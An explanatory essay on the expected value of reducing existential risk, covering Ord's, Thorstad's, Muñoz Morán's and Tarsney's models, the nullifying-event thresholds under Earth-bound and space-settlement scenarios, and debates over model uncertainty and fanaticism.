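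The calculations so far assume that every century is worth the same, but later ones could be worth more if populations grow or people live better and longer lives. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ when the $n$th century from now is worth $n$, $n^2$ or $n^3$ times $v$, again assuming constant risk. The table shows the results as multiples of $fv$.

| Value of the $n$th century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
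|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $n \times v$ | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| $n^2 \times v$ | 45 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| $n^3 \times v$ | 605 | 735,050 | about 750 million |

Growth makes reducing extinction risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the increase is much larger when the risk is low. With growth, most of the value lies in distant centuries, which a civilisation in constant danger is unlikely to reach.

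In the cubic case, people spread out from the Earth in all directions at a fixed speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. This case gives a large number even at a risk of 20 per cent, but only if the expansion starts now. The thirteenth century from now contributes most to the total, and it would have to be about 2,200 times as valuable as the present one. Thorstad notes that the result would be much smaller if the expansion began later.

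If value grows exponentially, the growth can offset the risk entirely. At a risk of 10 per cent per century, Sittler calculates that growth of about 11 per cent per century would keep the expected value of each future century constant, so the total would grow without limit. World population grew much faster than that over the last century, more than tripling, but it can't keep growing like this for long. Thorstad uses income to illustrate the problem. If average income grew at 2.1 per cent a year from $12,000, it would exceed $10<sup>100</sup> within 11,000 years.

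### Protection that lasts

The gain of $fv$ is for a one-off risk reduction. If an action instead cuts the risk by a fraction $f$ in every century from now on, the saved worlds are also safer later. Replacing $r$ with $(1-f)r$ in the formula for the value of the future gives a gain of

$$\frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{v}{r}$$

At a constant extinction risk of 20 per cent, a lasting cut of one tenth is worth about 0.56 centuries, compared with 0.1 for a one-off cut. A lasting cut of nine tenths is worth 45 centuries, compared with 0.9 for a one-off cut. Thorstad considers even 45 centuries modest for such an enormous achievement. Removing all extinction risk for the next ten centuries would be worth just ten centuries if the risk then returned to its old level.

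Lasting protection is worth much more if the risk is already low. The economist Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, puts the risk that should count when we weigh future welfare at less than 0.01 per cent a year, or about 1 per cent per century. At 0.01 per cent a year, cutting the risk by a tenth for one century adds 10 years to civilisation's expected lifetime, whereas cutting it by a tenth permanently adds about 1,100 years.

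Economists often treat the chance of extinction as a discount rate, giving less weight to later benefits because nobody may be there to enjoy them. Ng objects to taking this rate as given when people can change it. If a bushfire threatens your house, you have less reason to redecorate but more reason to clear the surrounding vegetation. Similarly, a higher risk of extinction weakens the case for investments that only make later generations richer, but it can strengthen the case for reducing that risk.

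Ng acknowledges that a greater danger leaves more risk to remove but also makes the benefits of removing it less likely to last. In Ord's model, these two effects cancel exactly when the risk is cut by a given proportion, so Ng's argument succeeds only if the threat is temporary or is easier to reduce when it is large.

Lasting protection might also matter more than getting through the present danger. Suppose again that the risk is 20 per cent this century and one in 10,000 in each later century. Halving this century's risk would add about 1,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Halving the risk in every later century would add about 8,000, because it would double the expected length of the safe future that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of reaching.

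It is hard to think of actions that would keep reducing extinction risk far into the future. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today could still be reducing risk in millions of years. Ord is more hopeful. He suggests that arms control developed for nuclear weapons might carry over to later dangers, or that stable institutions might deal with new risks as they arise. But he expects later generations to start reducing extinction risk systematically if it is clearly worth doing. This would make the future longer and increase the value of surviving until then, but it would also mean that a lasting institution founded now made only a temporary difference, like a scientific discovery made earlier than it otherwise would have been.

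### Combining risk, growth and lasting protection

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends Ord's model by measuring time in years instead of centuries and letting protection last for any number of years. In his worked example, the risk is 20 per cent over the next century and 0.01 per cent a year after that, and an action halves the risk for five years.

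The action raises the expected length of the future from about 5,117 years to 5,145, so it is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. Multiplying the action's effect on survival, a little over half a percentage point, by the length of the future gives a similar result. The example assumes that the world ends after 10,000 years in any case. Without that limit, the action would be worth about 45 years.

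He then combines four patterns of risk with five patterns of growth. The risk can stay constant, fall after one dangerous period, return for a second dangerous period, or decline gradually. Value can stay constant, grow in proportion to time, its square or its cube, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply before levelling off. The table gives the value of an action that cuts risk by 0.01 per cent of its level for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it is today.

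| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.009 | 0.9 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.007 | 0.7 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The action is worth about four hours if risk and value are constant, but more than 50,000 years if there is one dangerous period and value grows cubically. Adding a second dangerous period reduces the value by only about a fifth. If risk declines gradually, the action is worth barely more than under constant risk, presumably because risk stays high for too long at the rate of decline he chose.

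Muñoz Morán also varies how long the protection lasts. With constant risk and value, 500 years of protection is worth about 300 times as much as a single year. Extending it to 2,000 years raises its value by less than half, because a civilisation in constant danger is unlikely to survive long enough to benefit. He suspects protection rarely lasts more than 50 years, partly because political and technological changes weaken it, and partly because someone else would often have done something similar later.

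None of the 20 combinations gives an infinite value, which avoids the problem of one combination outweighing all the others however small its probability. But a large finite value can still outweigh the others at a tiny probability, although Rethink Priorities infer that it cannot. If someone gives a one-in-1,000 chance to cubic growth after a single dangerous period, that case alone contributes about 55 years to the expected value of an action that would be worth about three days with constant value.

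### Are the large estimates mistaken?

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that well-known estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are far too high. (*Ethics* published the paper in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.) One such estimate comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives, so lowering extinction risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> seems to be worth 100 million lives.

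#### Total risk and risk per century

Thorstad first objects that Bostrom's calculation concerns the total risk over a billion years, whereas people today can mainly affect the risk in their own century. To have even a 10<sup>-8</sup> chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent some experts estimate for this century. A tiny reduction in total risk may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk each century.

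In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord accepts the arithmetic but says there only has to be some chance that this fall in later risk will happen regardless of the action Bostrom is valuing. He finds this plausible because nautiluses, as a family, have survived for about 500 million years, so some forms of life evidently face very low risks.

Ord is right that an action can be worth a lot without making later centuries safer. But its value is proportional to the chance that they become safer anyway. Ord suggests that a chance of one in a million would be enough. In Bostrom's scenario, that chance would contribute only 10<sup>10</sup> expected lives, and the action would gain about 100 lives from it instead of 100 million. Reaching Bostrom's figure would require a much higher probability or a much larger future. Ord's own estimate of the probability is much higher than one in a million.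 The nautilus and the horseshoe crab provide little support for that estimate because they are such exceptional survivors.

#### Other dangers

The second complaint is that people who estimate the value of reducing one risk tend to ignore the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of extinction from biological causes by 1 per cent in relative terms. They assumed that, without extinction, Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of biological risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

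Thorstad recalculates this with a total extinction risk of 20 per cent per century. If the biological programme works only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 per year of life. If it also works in every later century, the cost is between $7,100 and $20,000. He puts the best global health programmes at about $100 per year of life. Even with a total risk of only 1 per cent per century, the biological programme would cost $1,800 to $5,000 per year of life if it works only in this century.

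The increase from $18 to about $35,000 comes entirely from how long humanity is assumed to survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed 10,000 centuries, while Thorstad's 20 per cent risk implies only five, 2,000 times fewer.

Ord agrees that persistently high risk would reduce the benefit from "overwhelming" to "large", and says he made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*. But he considers it more controversial to assume that risk will stay high than to assume that humanity will last as long as a typical species. He adds that uncertainty about future risk usually makes the expected future longer. A one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself add more than a million years to the expected length.

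That is correct for the length of the future, but a long expected future isn't enough to make risk reduction valuable. Thorstad points out in a footnote that such estimates multiply the average risk by the average size of the future, even though the riskiest worlds have the shortest futures.

Multiplying the average risk by the average value of survival can greatly overstate what a reduction in risk is worth. Suppose extinction risk is equally likely to be 20 per cent in every century or 0.02 per cent in every century. The average risk is about 10 per cent, and getting through this century gains us about 2,500 centuries on average, each worth $v$. Multiplying these averages suggests that cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is worth $250fv$. But the cut is worth exactly $fv$ in both the dangerous world and the safe one, so it is worth $fv$ overall. Risk reduction is extremely valuable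 because of the chance that risk is high now and low later in the same world.

#### Fewer people

Thorstad's last complaint is that estimates such as 10<sup>14</sup> assume the population will be roughly as large as the available space can support. But women worldwide had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in many countries the average is well below the two or so needed to keep the population stable.

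The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Lowering extinction risk by 10<sup>-8</sup> would then be worth at most 300 lives, even if no catastrophe ever happened. Thorstad suggests that increasing the future population might be more important than preventing its extinction.

Birth rates could change many times over thousands of years, so treating this as a firm prediction would be rash. In his reply, Ord argues that the number of people the Earth can support is a better rough guide to the very long run than current trends. He also says that adding some chance of permanent population decline would hardly change the expected number of lives. Even a 90 per cent chance would only divide that number by about ten.

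*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) similarly argues that correcting for all three complaints removes a few orders of magnitude, but that a modest chance of reaching safety still makes risk reduction immensely valuable because the future could contain as many as 10<sup>52</sup> people. The multiplication is valid, but the result depends almost entirely on the most extreme futures. Ord himself thinks critics would do better to accept such estimates as expected values and ask whether we should be guided by expected values that come mostly from improbable outcomes.

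## How fast a difference can decay before the far future stops mattering

Preventing extinction does little for the far future if something else soon causes extinction anyway. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney works out how soon that would have to happen for ordinary health care to be a better use of money.

### Two ways to spend $1 million

Tarsney imagines a philanthropist choosing between two grants of $1 million. One pays for health programmes in poor countries. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that the cheapest of these, vitamin A supplements, saved a life for about $3,000. Tarsney counts each life saved as 30 years of healthy life, so this grant buys about 10,000 healthy years.

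The other grant pays for research on new pathogens that might end civilisation. Tarsney ignores any good the grant does in the next 1,000 years and asks whether its later benefits are worth more than 10,000 healthy years of life.

He makes three assumptions that suit longtermism: that we can assign exact probabilities to everything relevant, that more total well-being is better, and that we should maximise expected value. On factual questions he mostly chooses numbers that favour the health grant.

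Suppose the research succeeds, and in 1,000 years there is a civilisation that would otherwise have died out. The research keeps making a difference until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event. A negative nullifying event, such as a war or another pathogen, destroys the civilisation. A positive one creates a civilisation where extinction would have left none, because another species evolves or aliens arrive. After either kind of event, the world is in the same state whichever grant the philanthropist chose.

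"Exogenous" means only that the choice of grant doesn't affect the probability of these events. A civilisation can still cause them, for example by starting a war.

Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a single yearly rate, $r$, which is $a + b$ in the two-state model. The chance that no nullifying event has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$, so $r$ acts as a discount rate on the research's benefits. If $r$ is one in 10,000 per year, benefits 10,000 years into the far future keep 37 per cent of their value, but those 100,000 years into it keep less than 0.01 per cent.

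### How much the research changes the odds

Tarsney next estimates $p$, the amount by which the research raises the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years. He takes one percentage point as a safe minimum for how much humanity could raise that chance if everyone worked on nothing else until then. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would work 10<sup>16</sup> hours over the 1,000 years. The grant would hire ten people for a year, or 20,000 hours, which is two trillionths of that total. If every hour contributes equally, $p$ is two trillionths of one percentage point, which is 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>, or one in 50 trillion.

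Tarsney thinks this is almost certainly far too low. The first people to work on a neglected problem usually achieve more than the last, and work done today can prevent catastrophes that work done in 500 years would be too late to stop.

In a 2022 critique, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that the model starts to discount the effect only after 1,000 years, so the estimate assumes that the effect lasts that long, which is what sceptics doubt most. They also point out that the research might backfire, and that some protection fades by itself. If today's leaders are taught to defuse nuclear crises, for example, their successors may never learn how.

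The last point matters less than it seems to, because the lesson can be forgotten after ten years and still have prevented a war in the fifth year. Only the survival of civilisation has to persist. The gap of 1,000 years is a weakness, but its effect on the numbers may be modest. If extinction risk stayed at Ord's one in six per century, a world saved this century would have a 19 per cent chance of surviving the next nine centuries. The effect after 1,000 years would then be about a fifth of the effect on this century's survival. Doubts about whether anyone can tell which research helps could reduce $p$ by much more.

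### If humanity stays on Earth

In Tarsney's simpler model, humanity never settles other stars, and each year of civilisation is worth 6 billion healthy years, roughly what he thinks it is worth today. Multiplying this by $p$ gives 0.00012 healthy years, so the research produces about one hour of healthy life per year for as long as its effect lasts. On average that is $1/r$ years, so the research is better than the health grant if

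$$\frac{2 \times 10^{-14} \times 6 \times 10^{9}}{r} > 10{,}000$$

which requires $r$ to be below 1.2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per year. In other words, the difference would have to last more than 80 million years on average. Tarsney also assumes that the Earth becomes uninhabitable after 500 million years, but this barely changes the threshold.

This condition is extremely hard to meet. The highest estimate for typical mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, is 150 times the threshold, and it excludes man-made dangers. Tarsney thinks that even the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could exceed the threshold. Even if no nullifying event could ever happen, the research would be worth only six times as much as the health grant.

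But the threshold is proportional to $p$, and other estimates of $p$ are much higher. Tarsney derives three for comparison, two from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on biological risks and one from Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The last column shows the result of applying the same formula to each.

| Basis of the estimate | Rise in the chance of survival, $p$ | The research is better if $r$ is below (per year) |
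|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's safe minimum | 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0.000000012 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, lowest biological risk | 6.4 × 10<sup>-14</sup> | 0.000000038 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, highest biological risk | 8 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 0.00048 |
| Todd | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.06 |

These comparisons are rough, partly because they ignore the risks in the centuries before the far future begins. Still, under Todd's estimate the difference would have to last only about 17 years into the far future. The Earth-bound case therefore depends at least as much on what the money can achieve today as on how stable civilisation will be.

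### If humanity settles the stars

Tarsney's other model assumes that people begin to settle other star systems in 1,000 years and spread in every direction at a constant speed. Most of its numbers are again cautious:

- **Speed.** The settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Some researchers think more than nine tenths is possible, but collisions with gas and dust may slow ships down inside the galaxy. Tarsney admits that this is one of his less cautious choices, since the Voyager 1 probe is moving nearly 2,000 times more slowly.
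- **People.** Each star supports 300 million people with lives about as good as happy lives today. This is far below the Earth's population because most stars are small and dim, and many have no planet like ours.
- **Stars.** The Milky Way has about 200 billion stars. Tarsney spreads them evenly over a sphere with a radius of 130,000 light-years, which gives 0.000022 per cubic light-year. Space beyond the galaxy has about 76,000 times fewer stars for its volume.
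- **The end.** Civilisation can last until the last stars burn out in about 10<sup>14</sup> years. This limit hardly matters, because the research either wins or loses long before then.

The model uses an average spacing between stars, which underestimates early growth because stars near the Sun are closer together. It also assumes that every new settlement is fully productive as soon as people arrive, which has the opposite effect.

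After $t$ years, settlers have reached every star within $0.1t$ light-years. The volume of that sphere, multiplied by the density of stars, gives about $9.2 \times 10^{-8}\, t^3$ stars, or 92,000 after the first 10,000 years. At 300 million people per star, civilisation is then producing about $27.6\, t^3$ healthy years per year. Multiplying by $p$, discounting at the rate $r$ and adding up over all future years gives

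$$2 \times 10^{-14} \times 27.6 \int_0^\infty t^3 e^{-rt}\,dt = 2 \times 10^{-14} \times 27.6 \times \frac{6}{r^4} \approx \frac{3.3 \times 10^{-12}}{r^4}$$

This is more than 10,000 healthy years if $r$ is below 1.35 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, or about 1.3 per cent per century. (At that rate, the people still on Earth add less than one healthy year to the total.)

The fourth power appears because stability helps in two ways. If nullifying events become ten times rarer, the difference lasts ten times as long. In that time, settlers also travel ten times as far and reach a thousand times as many stars. Together, these effects make the research 10,000 times as valuable.

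The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

| Rate of nullifying events, $r$ (per year) | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity settles the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-2</sup> | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10<sup>-4</sup> | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.012 | 47 million |
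| 10<sup>-8</sup> | 1.2 | 450 billion |

At the highest rate, space settlement makes almost no difference because civilisation rarely lasts long enough to reach many stars. The fourth-power rule then holds until settlers fill the Milky Way after 1.3 million years. Growth slows in the emptier space beyond and picks up again if civilisation lasts long enough to settle many other galaxies.

Tarsney considers the threshold of 1.35 × 10<sup>-4</sup> to be at the high end of plausible long-run rates, but he doesn't think higher rates are unreasonable. Most published estimates of today's existential risk imply at least 10<sup>-4</sup> per year. The most pessimistic academic estimate he knows is from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gives humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.7 per cent per year. If Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century continued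 for ever, the research would be worth little more than four months of healthy life, even with space settlement.

The choice of comparison has little effect on the threshold. In his 2019 draft, Tarsney compared the research with cash transfers to very poor people, which he valued at 3,000 healthy years, and the threshold was 1.82 × 10<sup>-4</sup>. The health programme in the published version was more than three times as demanding a comparison, but it lowered the threshold by only about a quarter. Because of the fourth power, a programme 100 times as good as the published one would still only lower the threshold to about 4 × 10<sup>-5</sup>.

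The research can also be worth more than the health grant without any benefits in the very distant future. At a rate of 10<sup>-5</sup>, it is worth 33,000 times as much, and 99 per cent of that value comes in the first million years. Tarsney concludes that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions.

### When nobody knows the rate

Nobody knows the rate of nullifying events to within a factor of 1,000. Using the average of the plausible rates greatly underestimates how long a difference can be expected to last.

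Suppose the difference is equally likely to decay at a rate of 10<sup>-2</sup> or 10<sup>-6</sup> per year. It would last 100 years on average at the first rate and a million at the second, so its expected lifetime is about 500,000 years. Calculating the lifetime from the average rate, about 0.005 per year, would give only 200 years.

The two calculations disagree because the high-rate scenario soon stops contributing anything. If no nullifying event has happened after 1,000 years, the rate is almost certainly the low one, because the chance of lasting that long at the high rate is about 1 in 22,000. The expected rate therefore falls over time, even though the rate is constant in each scenario.

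| Years into the far future | Chance of no nullifying event if the rate is 10<sup>-2</sup> | The same, if the rate is 10<sup>-6</sup> | Expected yearly rate, if no such event has happened yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 99.99% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 99.95% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 99.9% | 0.00015% |

In general, Tarsney notes, an uncertain discount rate behaves more and more like the lowest possible rate as we look further ahead.

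Space settlement makes the effect much stronger. At a rate of 0.005, the research would be worth about 11 days of healthy life. If the rate is equally likely to be 10<sup>-2</sup> or 10<sup>-6</sup>, the research would be worth about 24 million times as much as the health grant.

#### How little optimism is enough

Even odds of a stable future are generous, so Tarsney asks how small the chance could be. He sets minimum probabilities for a few favourable possibilities and argues that it would be overconfident to go lower. He doesn't assign a probability to every possible value of each number in the model, because the result would depend on guesses about the most extreme values.

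He gives space settlement at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. If it happens, he gives at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to a nullifying rate of 10<sup>-6</sup> or less, and at least a 1 in a million chance to a future in which people build Dyson spheres, machines that surround stars and capture most of their energy. These could power computers that support 10<sup>25</sup> happy simulated lives per star. For the remaining probability, he uses pessimistic assumptions, including a nullifying rate of 10<sup>-3</sup>.

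| Favourable possibilities included | Their combined probability | Minimum value of the research, as a multiple of the health grant |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement only | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 |
| Settlement and a low rate | 1 in a million | 47 |
| Settlement and Dyson spheres | 1 in a billion | 1,100 |
| All three | 1 in a trillion | 158 billion |

He also gives a 1 in 100 chance that settlers will travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light. This raises the minimum for settlement and Dyson spheres about sixfold, to 6,800, but hardly changes the other rows.

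An anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of Dyson spheres or such fast travel might be as low as 10<sup>-1000</sup>. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, since both seem physically possible and future people would have reasons to want them. The second row assumes neither Dyson spheres nor such fast travel. At a rate of 10<sup>-6</sup>, the research is worth 47 million times as much as the health grant, so it has the higher expected value if the chance that settlement happens and the rate is that low is more than about one in 47 million.

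If humanity stays on Earth, uncertainty does not help the case for the research in the same way. When $p$ is 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>, the research can never be worth more than six times as much as the health grant, so even a 10 per cent chance of perfect stability would not be enough to make it worth more than the grant.

### Do critics ignore model uncertainty?

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Chappell (2025) accuses Thorstad and other critics of relying too heavily on a single best guess. Someone may be 99 per cent confident in a model in which the far future is unimportant, but if they give the other 1 per cent to a model with enormous stakes, the expected stakes are still enormous. Chappell concludes that Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils are not enough, because critics would have to show that the most favourable scenario is "not just unlikely, but vanishingly so".

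Chappell made a related argument in an earlier post, *x-risk agnosticism*. He thinks people who are unsure how to estimate existential risk should spread their confidence over several methods. He puts the risk this century at about 1 per cent, and compares the case for acting on it to the case for paying safety engineers at a nuclear power plant, who are worth employing even though an accident is very unlikely.

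Thorstad responds to this kind of argument, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", in *Epistemics (Part 10)* on his blog Reflective Altruism. He thinks people who give a substantial probability to a strong and implausible claim should support it with evidence, and that 1 per cent is not a modest default.

Chappell is right that showing a stable future is improbable does not show that reducing extinction risk has a low expected value. In Tarsney's settlement model, a critic would have to argue that the probability of a stable future is below one in 47 million, and Thorstad's objections to the time of perils don't establish anything that low. But Thorstad is right that the probability needs support. Anyone can raise a scenario's stakes by describing a larger future, so if every scenario had a minimum probability of 1 per cent, the one with the largest future would dominate the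 expected value.

#### Whether near-certainty about later centuries is overconfident

Toby Crisford, commenting on Chappell's post, objected that both sides have to be extremely confident about something. Someone who gives a very long future a 10 per cent chance must also think that the chance of extinction is minuscule in many distant centuries. Crisford asked why that is less overconfident than giving the long future a minuscule chance.

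He later withdrew the objection, because the risk only has to fall in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of centuries humanity has survived. A species that has lasted a million centuries has good reason to think its risk per century is about one in a million or less.

How long a civilisation can expect to last depends heavily on how high the risk is to begin with. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive centuries, it lasts only about 13 centuries on average, even if the physical limit is a million centuries. If the risk in century $N$ is instead one tenth of $1/N$, it starts at 10 per cent and is still 0.2 per cent in the fiftieth century, but the expected lifetime under the same limit is about 260,000 centuries. Expecting a long future therefore requires the risk to be fairly low early on, though it doesn't require an absurdly confident claim about any particular century.

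#### When the probabilities are not exact

Anthony DiGiovanni raised a different problem in the same discussion. Chappell assumes that even a little confidence in a favourable model tips the balance, which holds if every probability is an exact number. But some people think the evidence about the far future supports only a range of probabilities. If they can say only that a grant changes the chance of survival by between minus and plus one in a trillion, a small additional reason for optimism shifts that range slightly but leaves part of it negative. Tarsney likewise restricts his conclusions to exact probabilities and expects longtermism to have more difficulty without them.

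### Is the rate constant and independent of our choices?

Tarsney assumes a constant rate only from 1,000 years in the future onward, so his assumption is compatible with a time of perils that ends before then, as Thornley points out in *Summary*. Tarsney chose a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly because he expected a more realistic pattern to favour longtermism.

A decay rate that falls later would help. Suppose the rate is 10<sup>-3</sup> per year for the first 10,000 years of the far future and 10<sup>-6</sup> afterwards. The difference has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting through the first period. If humanity stays on Earth, the lower later rate adds only about 45 years to the difference's average duration of 1,000 years. If humanity settles the stars, the research is worth more than 2,000 times as much as the health grant, compared with 0.00034 times as much if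 the rate never falls.

A rising rate would be worse than a constant one. Tarsney notes that people a century ago could hardly have imagined most of the dangers we fear today, so later technology may bring new ones. If the rate kept rising, even a civilisation that began the far future below the threshold might not last long enough for the research to do more good than the alternative.

The constant rate is also too simple for replacements once settlement begins. Suppose humanity dies out and a new civilisation evolves on Earth a million years later. The model counts this as erasing the difference, but had we survived, our descendants would by then have settled everything within 100,000 light-years, while the newcomers would have one planet. The newcomers would remain a million years behind, so our survival would still matter. Tarsney's model therefore underestimates the value of the research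 when most nullifying events are late replacements.

#### Worlds that are stable later may be safe now

Uncertainty about $r$ creates a more serious difficulty. Tarsney uses the same $p$ whether the far future turns out to be dangerous or stable. But if civilisation is stable later because it was never in much danger, there is little risk to remove now.

Multiplying the average reduction in risk by the average length of the future then exaggerates the gain, as in the estimates Thorstad criticised. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 10<sup>-2</sup> or 10<sup>-6</sup> for ever, and an action removes one hundredth of the total risk over the next 1,000 years. If the yearly risk is 10<sup>-2</sup>, the action raises the chance of surviving those 1,000 years by about one percentage point, and survivors can expect another 100 years on average, so the gain is one year. If the yearly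 risk is 10<sup>-6</sup>, the chance rises by only 0.001 percentage points, but survivors can expect another million years, so the gain is ten years. The average gain is 5.5 years, whereas multiplying the averages gives about 2,500 years.

Uncertainty about the rate can therefore support the argument only if some possible worlds are dangerous now and stable later. If the research removed only a thousandth as much risk in the stable worlds as Tarsney assumes, his minimum of 47 would fall to about 0.05 and the health grant would be the better choice, but the minimum that includes Dyson spheres would still be enormous.

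#### Choices that change the rate

Tarsney also assumes that choosing the research doesn't change the later rate of nullifying events. But a world that only just avoids disaster may be more fragile than average. With space settlement, the research loses fifteen sixteenths of its value if such worlds face twice the usual rate, and 99.99 per cent if they face ten times the usual rate.

The choice might also change the rate in worlds that would have survived anyway. Under the fourth-power rule, lowering the rate by a small fraction raises the value of a surviving future by about four times that fraction. If civilisation is almost certain to survive the next 1,000 years, permanently lowering the later rate by one part in 200 trillion would be worth as much as all the benefits Tarsney counts for the research.

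Research on pathogens could have good or bad side effects, such as leaving behind better safety practices or spreading dangerous knowledge. Most such effects probably disappear within decades or centuries and so don't affect the far future. But when $p$ is as small as 2 × 10<sup>-14</sup>, ignoring a side effect amounts to assuming that it is even smaller. A higher estimate of $p$ would make the comparison much less sensitive to side effects.

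### Small probabilities of vast payoffs

The case for the research now depends on two very unlikely events both happening. In the scenario with settlement and a low rate, the grant has a one in 50 trillion chance of saving civilisation, and the saved civilisation then has a one in a million chance of such a future. The combined probability is two in 10<sup>20</sup>.

Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up any certain good, however large, for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one. Tarsney suggests measuring how far a choice relies on such chances by removing an option's best and worst outcomes, up to some small probability at each end, and checking whether the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of about 10<sup>-18</sup> might be enough to make the health grant better. If $p$ is about 10<sup>-7</sup> and stability, settlement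 and vast populations are all more likely than not, we might have to ignore chances of 10<sup>-8</sup> or more for the same result.

Friedman and colleagues argue that Tarsney applies this reasoning selectively. If unlikely futures full of simulated people count in proportion to their size, so should the even larger number of happy lives promised by a stranger who claims magical powers and wants your wallet in return. This thought experiment is known as Pascal's mugging. Various religions also promise infinite rewards, so someone with no limit on fanaticism might have to spend everything on finding the right one. Chappell replies that he dismisses muggers because he gives their claims a vanishingly small probability, whereas he finds a stable future speculative but believable. He also rejects the fanatical conclusion that humanity should devote 99.9 per cent of its resources to reducing existential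 risk.

The same critics point out that Tarsney's minimum values depend on a footnote's assumption that, outside the Dyson-sphere scenario, an average settled star has an expected value of at least zero. Vast numbers of simulated minds could also suffer. Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the bad ones, but a calculation that counts very unlikely good futures has to count equally unlikely bad ones.

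#### Can we reject fanaticism?

A rule against fanaticism has its own problems. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that anti-fanatical intuitions, taken in full generality, conflict with three very plausible principles: that preferences should not run in a circle, that an option is better overall if it is better in the relevant outcomes (in a weak form), and that any outcome could be made better or worse.

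In a well-known kind of example, someone can either save 100 lives for certain or take a 99 per cent chance of saving a thousand times as many. Most people would prefer the gamble. Each further step again reduces the chance by 1 per cent of its current level and multiplies the lives by a thousand. After 3,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in ten trillion. Someone who accepts every step but prefers the original 100 lives to the final gamble has preferences that run in a circle.

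Someone who rejects fanaticism can refuse one of the steps, but must then explain why a slightly smaller chance of a vastly larger benefit is worse at that step. This makes it hard to state a satisfactory rule against fanaticism. This difficulty doesn't show that we must always maximise expected value, and Tarsney says that even a weak form of fanaticism needs more contentious assumptions.

Tarsney has also developed a less fanatical theory based on stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if, for every level of value, its chance of reaching that level is at least as high, and for some level it is higher. The value of the whole world depends mostly on things the philanthropist can't affect, and this background uncertainty can make a long shot dominate a safer option that it wouldn't dominate in isolation. Tarsney thinks the uncertainty is probably large enough that anti-fanatics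 must choose the research if it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline.

He concludes that the epistemic challenge is serious but does not defeat longtermism. People willing to maximise expected value whatever the probabilities should probably accept the longtermist conclusion, while others may need to be more optimistic about the facts to accept it. He adds that institutional reforms may face higher nullifying rates than extinction prevention, and that survival might persist without remaining good.

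#### A larger effect would make the problem easier

Much of the appearance of fanaticism comes from Tarsney's deliberately tiny estimate of what the grant can achieve. Friedman and colleagues cite the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that longtermists are asking for $30 million to lower the risk of an apocalypse by 0.0001 per cent. He thinks nobody can reliably calculate such a small change, and that the money could probably achieve much more. Even a 0.0001 per cent reduction for $30 million would be nearly two million times as large per dollar as Tarsney's estimate.

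At that scale, the case for preventing extinction hardly depends on the far future. Friedman and colleagues use a world population of 7 billion with a median age of 30 and a life expectancy of 70. On those figures, the people now alive would lose about 280 billion years of life if extinction happened today. Alexander's example works out at one chance in 30 million of preventing this for every $1 million, which is worth about 9,300 healthy years, almost as much as the health grant. A grant slightly more effective at preventing extinction would be better than the health programme even if civilisation were certain to end within a century or two.

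## Whether survival is reliably better than extinction

All the estimates of the research grant's effect on the far future assume that a year with a civilisation is better than a year without one. Persistence doesn't support that assumption, because it prolongs whatever difference in value there is, even if that difference is zero or negative.

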